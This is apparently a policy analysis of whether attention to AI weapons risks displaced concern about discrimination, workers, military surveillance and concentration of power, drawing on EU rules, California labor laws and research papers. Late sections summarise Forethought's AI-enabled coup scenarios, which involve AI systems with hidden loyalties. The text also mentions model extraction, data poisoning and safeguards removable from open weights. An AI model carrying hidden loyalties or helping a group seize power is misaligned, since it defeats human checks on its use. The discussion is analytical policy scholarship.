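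The other laws the drafters named are less relevant to hiring. The General Data Protection Regulation governs the use of personal data, and regulators are still working out how it applies to AI models. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, does not require such assessments.

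Regardless of the code, the Act still requires model developers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. However, a company learns of an incident only after someone has suffered harm, and a rejected applicant seldom knows that a model was the reason.

European law therefore still addresses discrimination, but it places most of the responsibility on the companies that build and use finished products, and little on the company that trains the model. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, gained its powers over new models only in August 2026, so it has had little time to show whether it will accept a developer's decision to leave discrimination out of an assessment.

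### Why discrimination left the list

Weapons held the same place on the list in December and March, so the weapons frame cannot easily explain what changed between them. The drafters published their criteria for selecting risks in December, and several fit weapons well, such as rapid harm, irreversible harm and the ability of a small group to cause great damage. But the drafters still included discrimination when they applied those criteria. Something else must have changed by March, although the weapons frame may help explain which risks stayed on the list.

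There is direct evidence of a wish to lighten the burden on companies. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop for civil society in March 2025 described the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules forbade them to identify the speaker, so it is unclear whether this was a drafter's view. CDT's joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, quotes the experts leading the work, who explained in a text published with the draft that they wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by adopting an approach that many companies already used.

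All these critics had taken a side, and they are not independent of each other. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European branch, which also signed the joint letter. The critics' claim that the chairs were under heavy pressure to attract company signatures is an inference, but the quotation about easy compliance comes from the drafters' text. A statement on the final chapter, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, also mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", which suggests that legal doubts and companies' interests both mattered.

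The weapons frame may have influenced the European code indirectly, through companies' existing safety frameworks. These concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. According to the joint letter, all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal seriously with human rights. Meta's and Google's left out bias. If companies wrote their frameworks around weapons, and the drafters then copied them to make compliance easy, the weapons frame helped shape the code without anyone in Brussels choosing weapons over discrimination.

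This is a limited form of crowding out. Two of the four compulsory risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, do not involve weapons. The crowding out also depended on the drafters' desire to make compliance easy. If they had been willing to ask more of companies, they could have added discrimination to the existing frameworks, as they had done less than three months earlier.

Hostility to "woke" AI is a weaker explanation for the March draft than for the American case. The draft appeared within days of NIST's decision to remove fairness from its research agreement, but the drafters also made it optional to assess child sexual abuse material, major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, which are not generally regarded as left-wing causes. A general effort to reduce developers' duties explains this range of changes much better.

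### What developers publish about social harm

Companies also decide for themselves what to report when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 of these reports, including technical papers, blog posts and system cards, with evaluations that appeared after release, mostly by outside researchers. The first version of the study covered 183 of these later sources, and the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covered 248.

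They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report that did not mention a subject scored 0, and a vague statement that the company checks for bias scored 1. A result on a named test with little explanation scored 2, and a report with enough detail to understand the evaluation properly scored 3. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items to check their agreement.

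Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Part of this gap results from how the sample was chosen. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for work on the seven subjects, so a paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias. They included developers' reports for every model, even reports that never mentioned bias. The developers' low score is still informative, but the gap exaggerates how much more careful outside evaluators are.

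Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. The yearly figures below combine their quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
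| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same company and found declines in reporting at Meta, Google and Anthropic, so the arrival of new developers with poor habits does not explain the whole fall in the average. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague mentions for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined in a similar way.

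The dates do not closely match the spread of the weapons frame. In the quarterly averages, most of the fall in environmental reporting had happened by the spring of 2023, when the box of test tubes reached the White House. The score for reporting on bias varied widely until mid-2023, stayed between 0.8 and 1.0 for a year, and then dropped from 0.87 to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024. That drop came a year after companies began warning publicly about bioweapons and several months before the second Trump administration took office. The score then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so the rise may not last, but it makes a steady decline less certain.

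To find out why companies report so little, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers in September 2025. One, at a for-profit company, said that bias was not a priority and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said that companies usually run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, it affects business results or a regulator requires it. Another said that companies worry about toxic output because it can embarrass them, while bias affects their reputation less. That helps explain why sensitive content kept a higher score.

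An interviewee also said that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations exist for it. The second claim is hard to accept, because outside researchers often evaluate bias in detail. The interviewee may have meant that no test is good enough for a company to rely on. Difficulty of measurement is an even weaker excuse for not reporting environmental costs, since developers reported them well in 2022 and then stopped. One interviewee said that companies kept quiet about the environment because they did not want to look bad.

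The reasons that Reuel and colleagues quote concern politics, reputation, cost and the absence of a legal duty, not weapons testing. Ten interviews are too few to represent the industry, and employees may not know why their managers set certain priorities. But if weapons evaluations had been taking staff away from work on bias, one of them might well have noticed.

The scores can't show whether attention to weapons replaced attention to bias, because Reuel and colleagues did not score weapons testing. They left out reports that developers produced jointly with bodies such as the British AI Security Institute, since these covered subjects outside the study, including biosecurity. Showing that one subject replaced the other would require at least scores for both, for the same companies over the same years. The study also measures what companies publish rather than what they test. A company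 that downplays bias may still test for it and keep the results to itself. The public then loses information, but the company has not necessarily moved any resources.

### Model cards and system cards

Evidence from a much larger set of developers suggests the opposite. A model card is a short document that describes a model's uses, limits and risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 model cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those left the template's request for information unchanged. After removing duplicates, the researchers extracted 2,863 different risks from the remaining 2,672 cards. They used the language model GPT-4o to find and classify the risks, and checked samples by hand.

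Discrimination and toxic content made up 44 percent of these risks, technical failures and limitations 37 percent, and malicious use of every kind, including weapons, only 4 percent. Rao and colleagues compared these shares with those in cards from October 2022 and found that the share for discrimination and toxicity had more than doubled, and that malicious use had grown about fourfold from a very low level. Bias therefore took up a larger part of what these developers wrote about risk while the weapons frame was becoming prominent.

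Most of these developers were not the companies that governments had in mind. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of models, many adapted from someone else's, and few of their developers could test whether a model helps with bioweapons. A sentence warning that a model "may reflect biases in its training data", by contrast, takes little effort to write. The study shows that the weapons frame had not displaced bias from ordinary developers' documentation by mid-2024, but it does not show how a frontier company divides its evaluators' time.

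Developers' warnings also matched recorded harm poorly. In a public database of AI incidents, discrimination and toxicity made up 27 percent of cases and malicious use 22 percent. By this measure, the developers on Hugging Face gave misuse too little attention, but most of the malicious cases were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which the weapons frame does not cover either. The database relies on news reports, which may miss biased decisions that the victims never discover.

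A later count suggests a different balance among popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for safety-related words. They found words from their CBRN list in the documentation for 256 models and words from their bias list in the documentation for 183.

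Those figures do not show that developers wrote more about weapons. The CBRN list included word stems as general as "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's coding capabilities could count as a reference to weapons. The method also recorded only whether a word appeared, so a single disclaimer counted as much as ten pages of test results. The finding that documentation varied mainly by developer is more reliable. Meta and Google used many safety-related words, while documentation for the Chinese Qwen models used few. A model's popularity made almost no difference.

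Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a count would be the most direct evidence about the companies that test their models for weapons risks. Counting pages would be a start but could mislead, because a company can run an automated bias test on thousands of prompts and report the result in one line, whereas a trial with human experts in biology takes several pages to explain. A good count would record how many separate evaluations each card describes, how detailed they are and who carried them out, and would track each company from 2022 onward.

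The scores by Reuel and colleagues show that these companies still report on bias. On average across the releases sampled, Google scored 2.0 on bias, OpenAI 1.47, Anthropic 1.22 and Mistral 0.27. Anthropic, which commissioned the red-teaming behind the White House briefing, reported on bias in more detail than some companies that had much less to do with the weapons frame. But its reporting on bias declined over time, and it scored zero on environmental impact and on the working conditions of data workers.

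## Jobs and working conditions

Critics often complain that talk of catastrophe has pushed workers off the agenda. Workers face at least three different harms from AI, and a law against one may do nothing about the others. Employers may eliminate jobs by automating them. They may also use software to schedule, rate, discipline or fire employees, a practice called automated management. And AI companies depend on people who label training data and moderate content, often for low pay.

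The crowding-out complaint applies differently to job loss, automated management and data work. The argument by Richards and colleagues about limited time and money applies most directly to job loss, which the 2023 British summit left to other bodies. The open letter objecting to the summit's agenda fits automated management, because it already affects people at work. For data workers, any crowding out probably affects disclosure, since developers publish very little about these workers' conditions. However, the employees whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed did not blame weapons testing for such gaps. Most of these critics had the extinction frame in mind, so their arguments apply only indirectly to the weapons frame.

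### Congress since 2023

Federal politicians also paid attention to labor while the weapons frame was spreading, in President Biden's executive order and in bipartisan bills on workers' rights. In July 2023, a few months after the White House briefing on the box of test tubes, senators introduced a No Robot Bosses Act to limit automated management. According to Karasik's *Robo Boss Rejection*, it had still not become law in October 2025. A year later, National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* described California as regulating AI at work "amid federal inaction".

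The attention of 2023 therefore did not lead to new federal duties on employers. If Congress had spent the time that labor needed on weapons, it should have passed a weapons law, but the Senate bill on screening DNA orders had stalled too. The weapons frame could still have crowded labor out of hearings and staff work, which are easier to shift between subjects than votes are. Testing that would require counting hearings by subject from 2023 to 2026.

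Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Texas and New York City went further, restricting automated tools in important employment decisions such as hiring or dismissal, according to National Law Review. California is the most useful case because, two years in a row, Governor Newsom decided whether to sign catastrophic-risk bills and workplace bills within days of each other.

### The veto of 2025

In September 2025 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. According to the legislature's analysis, the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the votes were 45 to 17 in the Assembly and 28 to 9 in the Senate. The bill would have required employers to tell workers before using an automated system to make decisions about their employment. Employers could not have relied solely on such a system to discipline, fire or "deactivate" a worker, which usually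 means closing a gig worker's account. Workers could also have requested the data behind a decision.

Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, two weeks after signing SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. SB 53 set up a way to report critical safety incidents and protected whistleblowers, according to the Governor of California (2025). The sequence looks like concern about catastrophe crowding out protections for workers.

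Newsom's reasons don't support that reading. In his veto message, reprinted in the California State Senate's *Governor’s Vetoes* (2025), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to harmless tools as well as harmful ones. He also objected to the bill's ban on employers using customer ratings as the main input to an automated system, because he thought ratings could help reward good employees. He wanted to see how well forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding a law. He did not mention frontier models or a need to choose between risks. The legislature had already passed both bills, so it was not short of time.

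Pressure from employers explains the veto better. On September 18, the California Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its allies asked Newsom to reject the bill, complaining of "unprecedented compliance burdens" and costly penalties for public and private employers of every size. After the veto, the chamber thanked him for hearing the coalition's concerns (CalChamber, 2025). His objection to the bill's breadth closely resembles theirs, though that doesn't prove the lobbying changed his mind.

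The number of businesses affected may matter more than how officials rank the risks. SB 53 puts duties on the few developers of frontier models, while SB 7 would have put duties on almost any employer that used software to manage people. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites an OECD survey in which 90 percent of American managers said they had at least one tool of this kind, compared with 79 percent in Europe and 40 percent in Japan. A labor law can therefore meet much wider opposition than a frontier-model law, even if legislators care equally about both.

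Newsom may still have been less willing to sign SB 7, another bill that business disliked, because he had just imposed duties on AI companies. That would be a form of crowding out, but nothing in his veto message suggests it, and the bill's main opponents were employers in general, not frontier developers.

### What the laws of 2026 require

The Senate let the veto stand in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation. By then the unions were sponsoring a narrower bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* compares SB 947 with the vetoed bill. The table adds details from the veto message and the final law.

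| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Nearly all, including hiring, promotion and job assignments | Discipline and dismissal |
| Workers | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice to workers | Before use, in most cases | After a decision that relied primarily on the system |
| Firing by software alone | Banned | Banned |
| Customer ratings | Banned as the main input | Reviewers may consult relevant reviews |

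The changes follow the veto message closely. Employers got the general notices removed and kept the use of ratings, while the unions kept the ban on firing by software alone. A count of state bills by subject would show one bill on automated management in each year but not how the bills differed.

California's SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the result. The employer must also give the employee written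 notice that software was the primary basis for the decision, and the employee may request a description of their own data.

An employer can avoid some of these duties. The law does not define "primarily relies", so a company may argue that software was only one factor and that it owes no review or notice. But once a worker or official shows that the employer used the system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The state labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Workers have no separate right to sue under it, but they may try to sue through an older California statute on labor violations. A union contract can waive the requirements if it meets certain conditions, including protection against algorithmic discrimination.

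The narrowing may also have left data workers with less protection, since many of them label data as contractors on online platforms. SB 7 would have covered contractors in California whose accounts were closed by a platform's software, but SB 947 does not. ITPro reports that legislators removed the protections for gig workers. None of the workplace laws that Newsom signed that day deals specifically with data labeling or content moderation. However, data workers had no law specific to them before, and there is no sign that concern about weapons led legislators to leave out contractors.

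In the same package, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1864, a biosecurity law that requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) puts worker protection in its headline and the biosecurity law near the end. The package is strong evidence that California did not have to choose between worker protection and biosecurity in 2026. It is weaker evidence that the weapons frame helped the labor laws, because the unions had their own reasons to press for them. Union sponsorship may explain why a law on automated management, which directly affects union members, came sooner than one on data labeling.

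### Job loss and the employment data

California's attention to job loss also grew in 2026. In May, Newsom ordered state agencies to study AI's effects on employment, but the order gave no new rights to workers who lost jobs to automation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) lists the results he wanted, including a dashboard of effects by sector, a report on early warning signs, and reviews of severance pay, job training and employee ownership. According to Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026), the order is meant to anticipate disruption and does not regulate AI systems directly.

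The order gave agencies 180 days to recommend changes to the state's law on layoff notices, and the legislature acted before that deadline. Under the existing law, an employer must give 60 days' notice before closing or relocating a workplace with at least 75 people, or laying off 50 or more people there within 30 days. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that SB 951, which the unions also sponsored and the Chamber opposed, requires more information in those notices from January 2027. If automation is wholly or substantially the cause, the employer must list the occupations affected, the tasks it is automating and the type of technology.

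The law requires disclosure, but an employer can still lay off as many people as before and owes them no extra severance. A company that wants to avoid publicity about its automation might also blame the layoffs on weak demand, which outsiders would find hard to disprove.

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from three Stanford University economists, who first published it in August 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends it with payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. The paper finds no economy-wide job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen about 11 percent since November 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, meaning those with more tasks that AI could do. In less exposed occupations, it has grown about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about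 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent a year earlier, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Other economists dispute the cause. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and employers may be less willing to train beginners remotely. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested the two explanations separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested them together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote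 work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasizes that, in their data, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared.

Two other studies give reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. Temple University's *New Temple Study Suggests Remote Work, Not AI, May Be Hurting Young Job Seekers* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that firms' adoption of AI was not the main reason for falling early-career employment in Denmark.

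The Stanford economists reply in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap remains when they control for remote work and for exposure to rising interest rates. They add that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall was more than a correction. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence predates widespread use of generative AI, and that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet show how much AI contributed.

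These studies partly measure different things. The junior share of new hires can fall because companies hire additional experienced workers, even if they hire as many beginners as before, whereas the Stanford figure tracks how many young people have jobs. Remote work and AI could both have contributed. For now the data justify concern about young workers but don't show conclusively that AI has taken their jobs.

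The employment data cannot explain why California took up automated management. Legislators introduced SB 7 in December 2024, eight months before the first Stanford estimates, and the bill concerned how employers treat workers, not how many they employ. The data may have influenced the order on job disruption and SB 951, which both came later, but the governor's announcement of the order includes no employment estimate. Union pressure and public worry are at least equally plausible influences, since messages about jobs had outperformed messages on every other theme in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues in October 2025.

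The new duties also fit the data poorly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. SB 947 applies when an employer disciplines or fires someone, and SB 951 applies when it closes, relocates or carries out a mass layoff. A company that stops recruiting graduates because AI now does their work would break neither law and would not have to file a notice.

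## Surveillance, military use and the concentration of power

California's workplace laws had unions behind them. Surveillance, military AI and the concentration of power are harder to limit because the governments and companies that would have to accept the limits often use the technology or gain power from it. Critics of the weapons frame say that it hid these harms from policymakers, and that its remedies make them worse by leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and officials. Only the first criticism is a claim of crowding out, since the remedies could make these harms worse even if officials had paid plenty of attention to them.

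### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that a fixation on CBRN weapons has kept policymakers from discussing ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), which in practice means finding people and objects, watching them and choosing which to attack. Most writers who allege crowding out blame the extinction frame rather than the weapons frame. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Whittaker is the president of Signal.

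Khlaaf and colleagues start their account with an idea they consider unproven, that models trained with more computing power develop new and unforeseen abilities. If this is true, a large enough model might help someone design, make or obtain a CBRN weapon. Governments would then want to know who is training the largest models and to stop the finished models from spreading. Khlaaf and colleagues say this reasoning led policymakers to rely on two measures.

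One measure is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a developer has legal duties. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The other measure restricts the release of a model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and retrain the model on their own computers, and the developer can't stop them. Biden's order called for oversight of who held the weights of dual-use models and how well the holders protected them.

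Khlaaf and colleagues think both measures fail at their intended purpose. Developers can match existing large models without coming near the threshold, and in 2024 almost no model had crossed it. Keeping weights secret doesn't fully protect a model, because an attacker can send it many questions and use the answers to recover some of its training data or to train an imitation. Secrecy is still of some use, because a fragment of training data can expose someone's private life but doesn't give the attacker a complete model with its safeguards removed.

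Their more important objection is that neither measure deals with military use. A targeting system can be a small, specialized model that never approaches the threshold. The threshold was also high enough that it effectively exempted the general-purpose models armed forces were already using.

The Israeli military has used AI systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy in Gaza, and Khlaaf and colleagues link the systems' error-prone use of personal data to a large number of civilian deaths. These are not foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, but companies were also offering foundation models to armed forces. Microsoft suggested to the US military that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help its computers recognize battlefield conditions. Primer Technologies, a defense contractor, advertised a platform that turns publicly available information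 into targeting reports.

Personal data connects these military uses with ordinary commercial AI. Developers train models on personal information that they or data brokers have collected, and the same information is useful for surveillance. People have already combined commercial face recognition with a foundation model to work out a stranger's name and job. A government might buy data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and train a model on it.

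Khlaaf and colleagues found no reliable way to remove personal details from a trained model, so they want policymakers to consider keeping such data out of commercial models. They also want legal limits on the sale of personal data to cover models trained on it. They suggest that armed forces may need to separate their systems from commercial ones, because an enemy could sabotage commercial systems by planting material in the training data.

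### Displacement or neglect

*Mind the Gap* is better evidence that policymakers neglected military surveillance than that the weapons frame crowded it out. Khlaaf and colleagues identify what the rules of 2023 and 2024 left out, but they do not measure how much attention officials paid to military surveillance before the weapons frame spread. They also leave the motive open, allowing that policymakers may not have considered these uses.

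Governments' own interests are another possible explanation. A government that buys targeting software has reason to exempt its armed forces from AI rules whether or not it worries about pathogens. If that is the main cause, rules written before 2023 should have the same gap, and so should rules in countries where officials seldom mention bioweapons. *Mind the Gap* contains neither comparison.

Some of the paper's own evidence counts against the idea that the weapons frame crowded out other harms. In February 2024, when that frame was well established in Washington, Biden issued an order restricting transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to "countries of concern", partly because those countries could use the data to improve their AI. The order did not cover models trained on such data, which is a serious gap. Still, officials evidently noticed the connection between personal data, AI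 and foreign surveillance, and acted on part of it.

Diplomats were also discussing military AI. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, published by the Arms Control Association, Pan complains of the opposite neglect, that the international bodies responsible for CBRN weapons are not ready for AI. According to a caption in the article, the September 2024 military AI summit in Seoul focused on the risks of military AI, as did "most multilateral discussions on AI". Pan and Khlaaf may both be right, since they describe different meetings. The Bletchley summit and the civilian safety institutes concentrated on what a member of the public might do with a model, while military forums discussed what armies might do with AI. Both groups could easily overlook a commercial model that a contractor adapts for targeting.

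By 2026 some experts were discussing weapons of mass destruction and military AI together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* grew out of meetings held with the Future of Life Institute on biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military integration. It recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the software before armed forces rely on AI for important decisions. In this case, concern about weapons of mass destruction did not replace concern about military AI. But the recommendations are not binding, and Khlaaf and Myers West had already gone further in *Safety Co-Option* (2025), which argues that AI companies' ideas of safety weaken the standards for military systems.

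### How control of dangerous models becomes control of AI

The complaint about remedies is aimed at the comparison of AI models to nuclear material. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) modeled a plan for AI governance on "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. A speaker in CDT's *Launch of NTIAs Public Consultation Process* (2024) recalled a venture capitalist making the comparison more bluntly, saying "you don't open source the Manhattan project". The consultation covered models with widely available weights. The resulting report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, listed restrictions on the weights of dual-use models among the possible policies.

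If officials accepted the comparison and learned that a new model could help a trained biologist make a pathogen more dangerous, they would want to keep its weights secret. A terrorist who had the weights could retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. But another company could train a similar model and publish it, so officials would also want the power to license developers. A licensed developer with secret weights would still sell access over the internet, and a customer might trick the model into giving dangerous help. Officials might therefore require vetted access, in which the developer or the government checks customers' identities and lets only approved customers use the dangerous functions.

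Each of these controls can leave fewer people in charge of the technology. When a developer keeps the weights, researchers and smaller companies must use the model on the developer's terms and may lose access at any time. Licensing favors companies that can afford tests and lawyers, and lets officials decide which models the public may use. Vetted access lets the developer or agency choose among customers, who may include its competitors and critics. A compute threshold that only triggers a report doesn't concentrate power by itself, but a licensing authority could use it to decide which developers need permission.

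The complaint is nearly as old as the weapons frame in AI policy. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that centralizing AI in the name of safety would leave it to groups rich enough to train models or unscrupulous enough to steal them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licenses and bans on open weights.

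Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation policies to reduce competition and make failures worse. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the few companies that train the best models would have the deep access that safety research requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also classify a safeguard as nonproliferation if it gives an AI system more personal data, such as a user's search history, to help it judge whether a request is malicious. A company trying to prevent misuse could therefore increase surveillance of its customers and collect more of the data that worries Khlaaf and colleagues.

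### Whether the controls would last

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nonproliferation can't be enforced, which seems to contradict the claim that it concentrates power. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that control of nuclear weapons depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They think AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are well known and publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

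If the best capabilities spread that quickly, a rule against sharing them cannot keep them in a few hands for long. The two claims are still compatible, because law-abiding companies and universities would obey a restriction while criminals and hostile states ignored it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect governments to respond to each leak with a stricter rule. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an earlier essay, similarly predicted that officials would need extraordinary powers to enforce licensing against unwilling developers and would gain a few years at most.

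The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the controls could last. His essay *Locked Down*, written after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, argues that AI depends on chips, large data centers and investment, all of which a government can control. Officials could also use the most advanced AI to detect rivals and stay ahead of them. Governments failed to control encryption because people could copy the software freely, which they can't do with a data center. If Leicht is right, restrictions could concentrate power for much longer than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

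Leicht describes how this might happen without anyone planning it. At first officials have no formal powers, but developers consult them anyway because they fear something worse. By his account, the administration stopped Anthropic from expanding access to its cybersecurity program, told OpenAI to delay its 5.6 models, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market temporarily. A 2026 executive order then gave the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models national security officials should oversee, and gave the government up to four weeks with a new model before release. The arrangement is voluntary, but an official who sees a model first can raise a concern or delay a test.

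He thinks the next stage is pressure on open-weight models through government purchasing rules and the companies that host them. Officials can present the leading models as both dangerous and foreign, because most of them are Chinese. Once part of the process becomes secret, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to run it.

Pathogens play a small part in Leicht's history. He mentions them as an expanding danger, but events involving hacking prompted these interventions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, became involved because small banks were worried about cybersecurity. The national-security frame therefore explains most of this episode better than the weapons frame does.

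### Coups and the case against open release

The most extreme worry is that someone will use AI to seize power illegally. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that a coup normally requires soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and that in mature democracies soldiers seldom do. AI that could replace them would remove this check. The report describes three dangers: AI staff loyal only to an institution's leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to AI abilities such as hacking, military research or political strategy.

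Controls meant for safety could give a few people exclusive access to dangerous AI abilities. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government centralizes AI development on national security grounds and restricts the most dangerous abilities to a few senior officials, including the president. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the restricted hacking tools to seize the army's robots and impose martial law. Forethought says all three dangers require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and this scenario also requires an army that has replaced many of its soldiers with robots. The scenario is an argument about what to prepare for and provides no evidence that present controls have made a coup more likely.

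Forethought weighs the risk of a coup, which grows when one person or group has exclusive access, against the risk that terrorists or foreign enemies get hold of a dangerous ability. Its advice to developers depends on the ability, rather than favoring release in every case.

| Ability | Who should have access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them | Wide release would be dangerous in itself |
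| Hacking and cyber defense | Defenders of critical systems first, others later | Defenders need time to fix weaknesses |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors | Others must be able to detect hidden loyalties |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public, where possible | One group with exclusive use could gain an overwhelming advantage |

The best argument against open release is that nobody can reliably keep safeguards in a model whose weights are public. According to Leicht, the administration accepted the release of Fable 5 only after Anthropic explained the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Someone with the weights could train such protections out. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a company that restricts access can widen it later. But Leicht's account of secrecy suggests that officials who control access may become unwilling to give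 up that control.

This reply is stronger for some models than for others. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that for the vast majority of models released by then, the known harms of broad access did not outweigh the apparent benefits, but it said that some future models might justify tighter limits. The Federation of American Scientists wants to delay and restrict broad access to abilities that favor attackers, although its report also discusses concentration of power as a danger.

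Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real. They would rather control dangerous materials and equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare for outbreaks, because these defenses work whether or not an attacker uses AI. This is a good answer in principle, since none of these defenses gives a company control over who may use a model. But it depends on governments doing work they have often neglected, such as passing the stalled American bill on DNA screening. Narayanan and Kapoor say that officials find restrictions on AI companies tempting partly because the executive branch can impose them alone.

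### Astra and its selected testers

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a practical test of vetted access. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

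OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the general version's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work. For example, they might block a hospital's security engineer from using Astra to examine a flaw she is trying to fix, while an approved company can use the full model.

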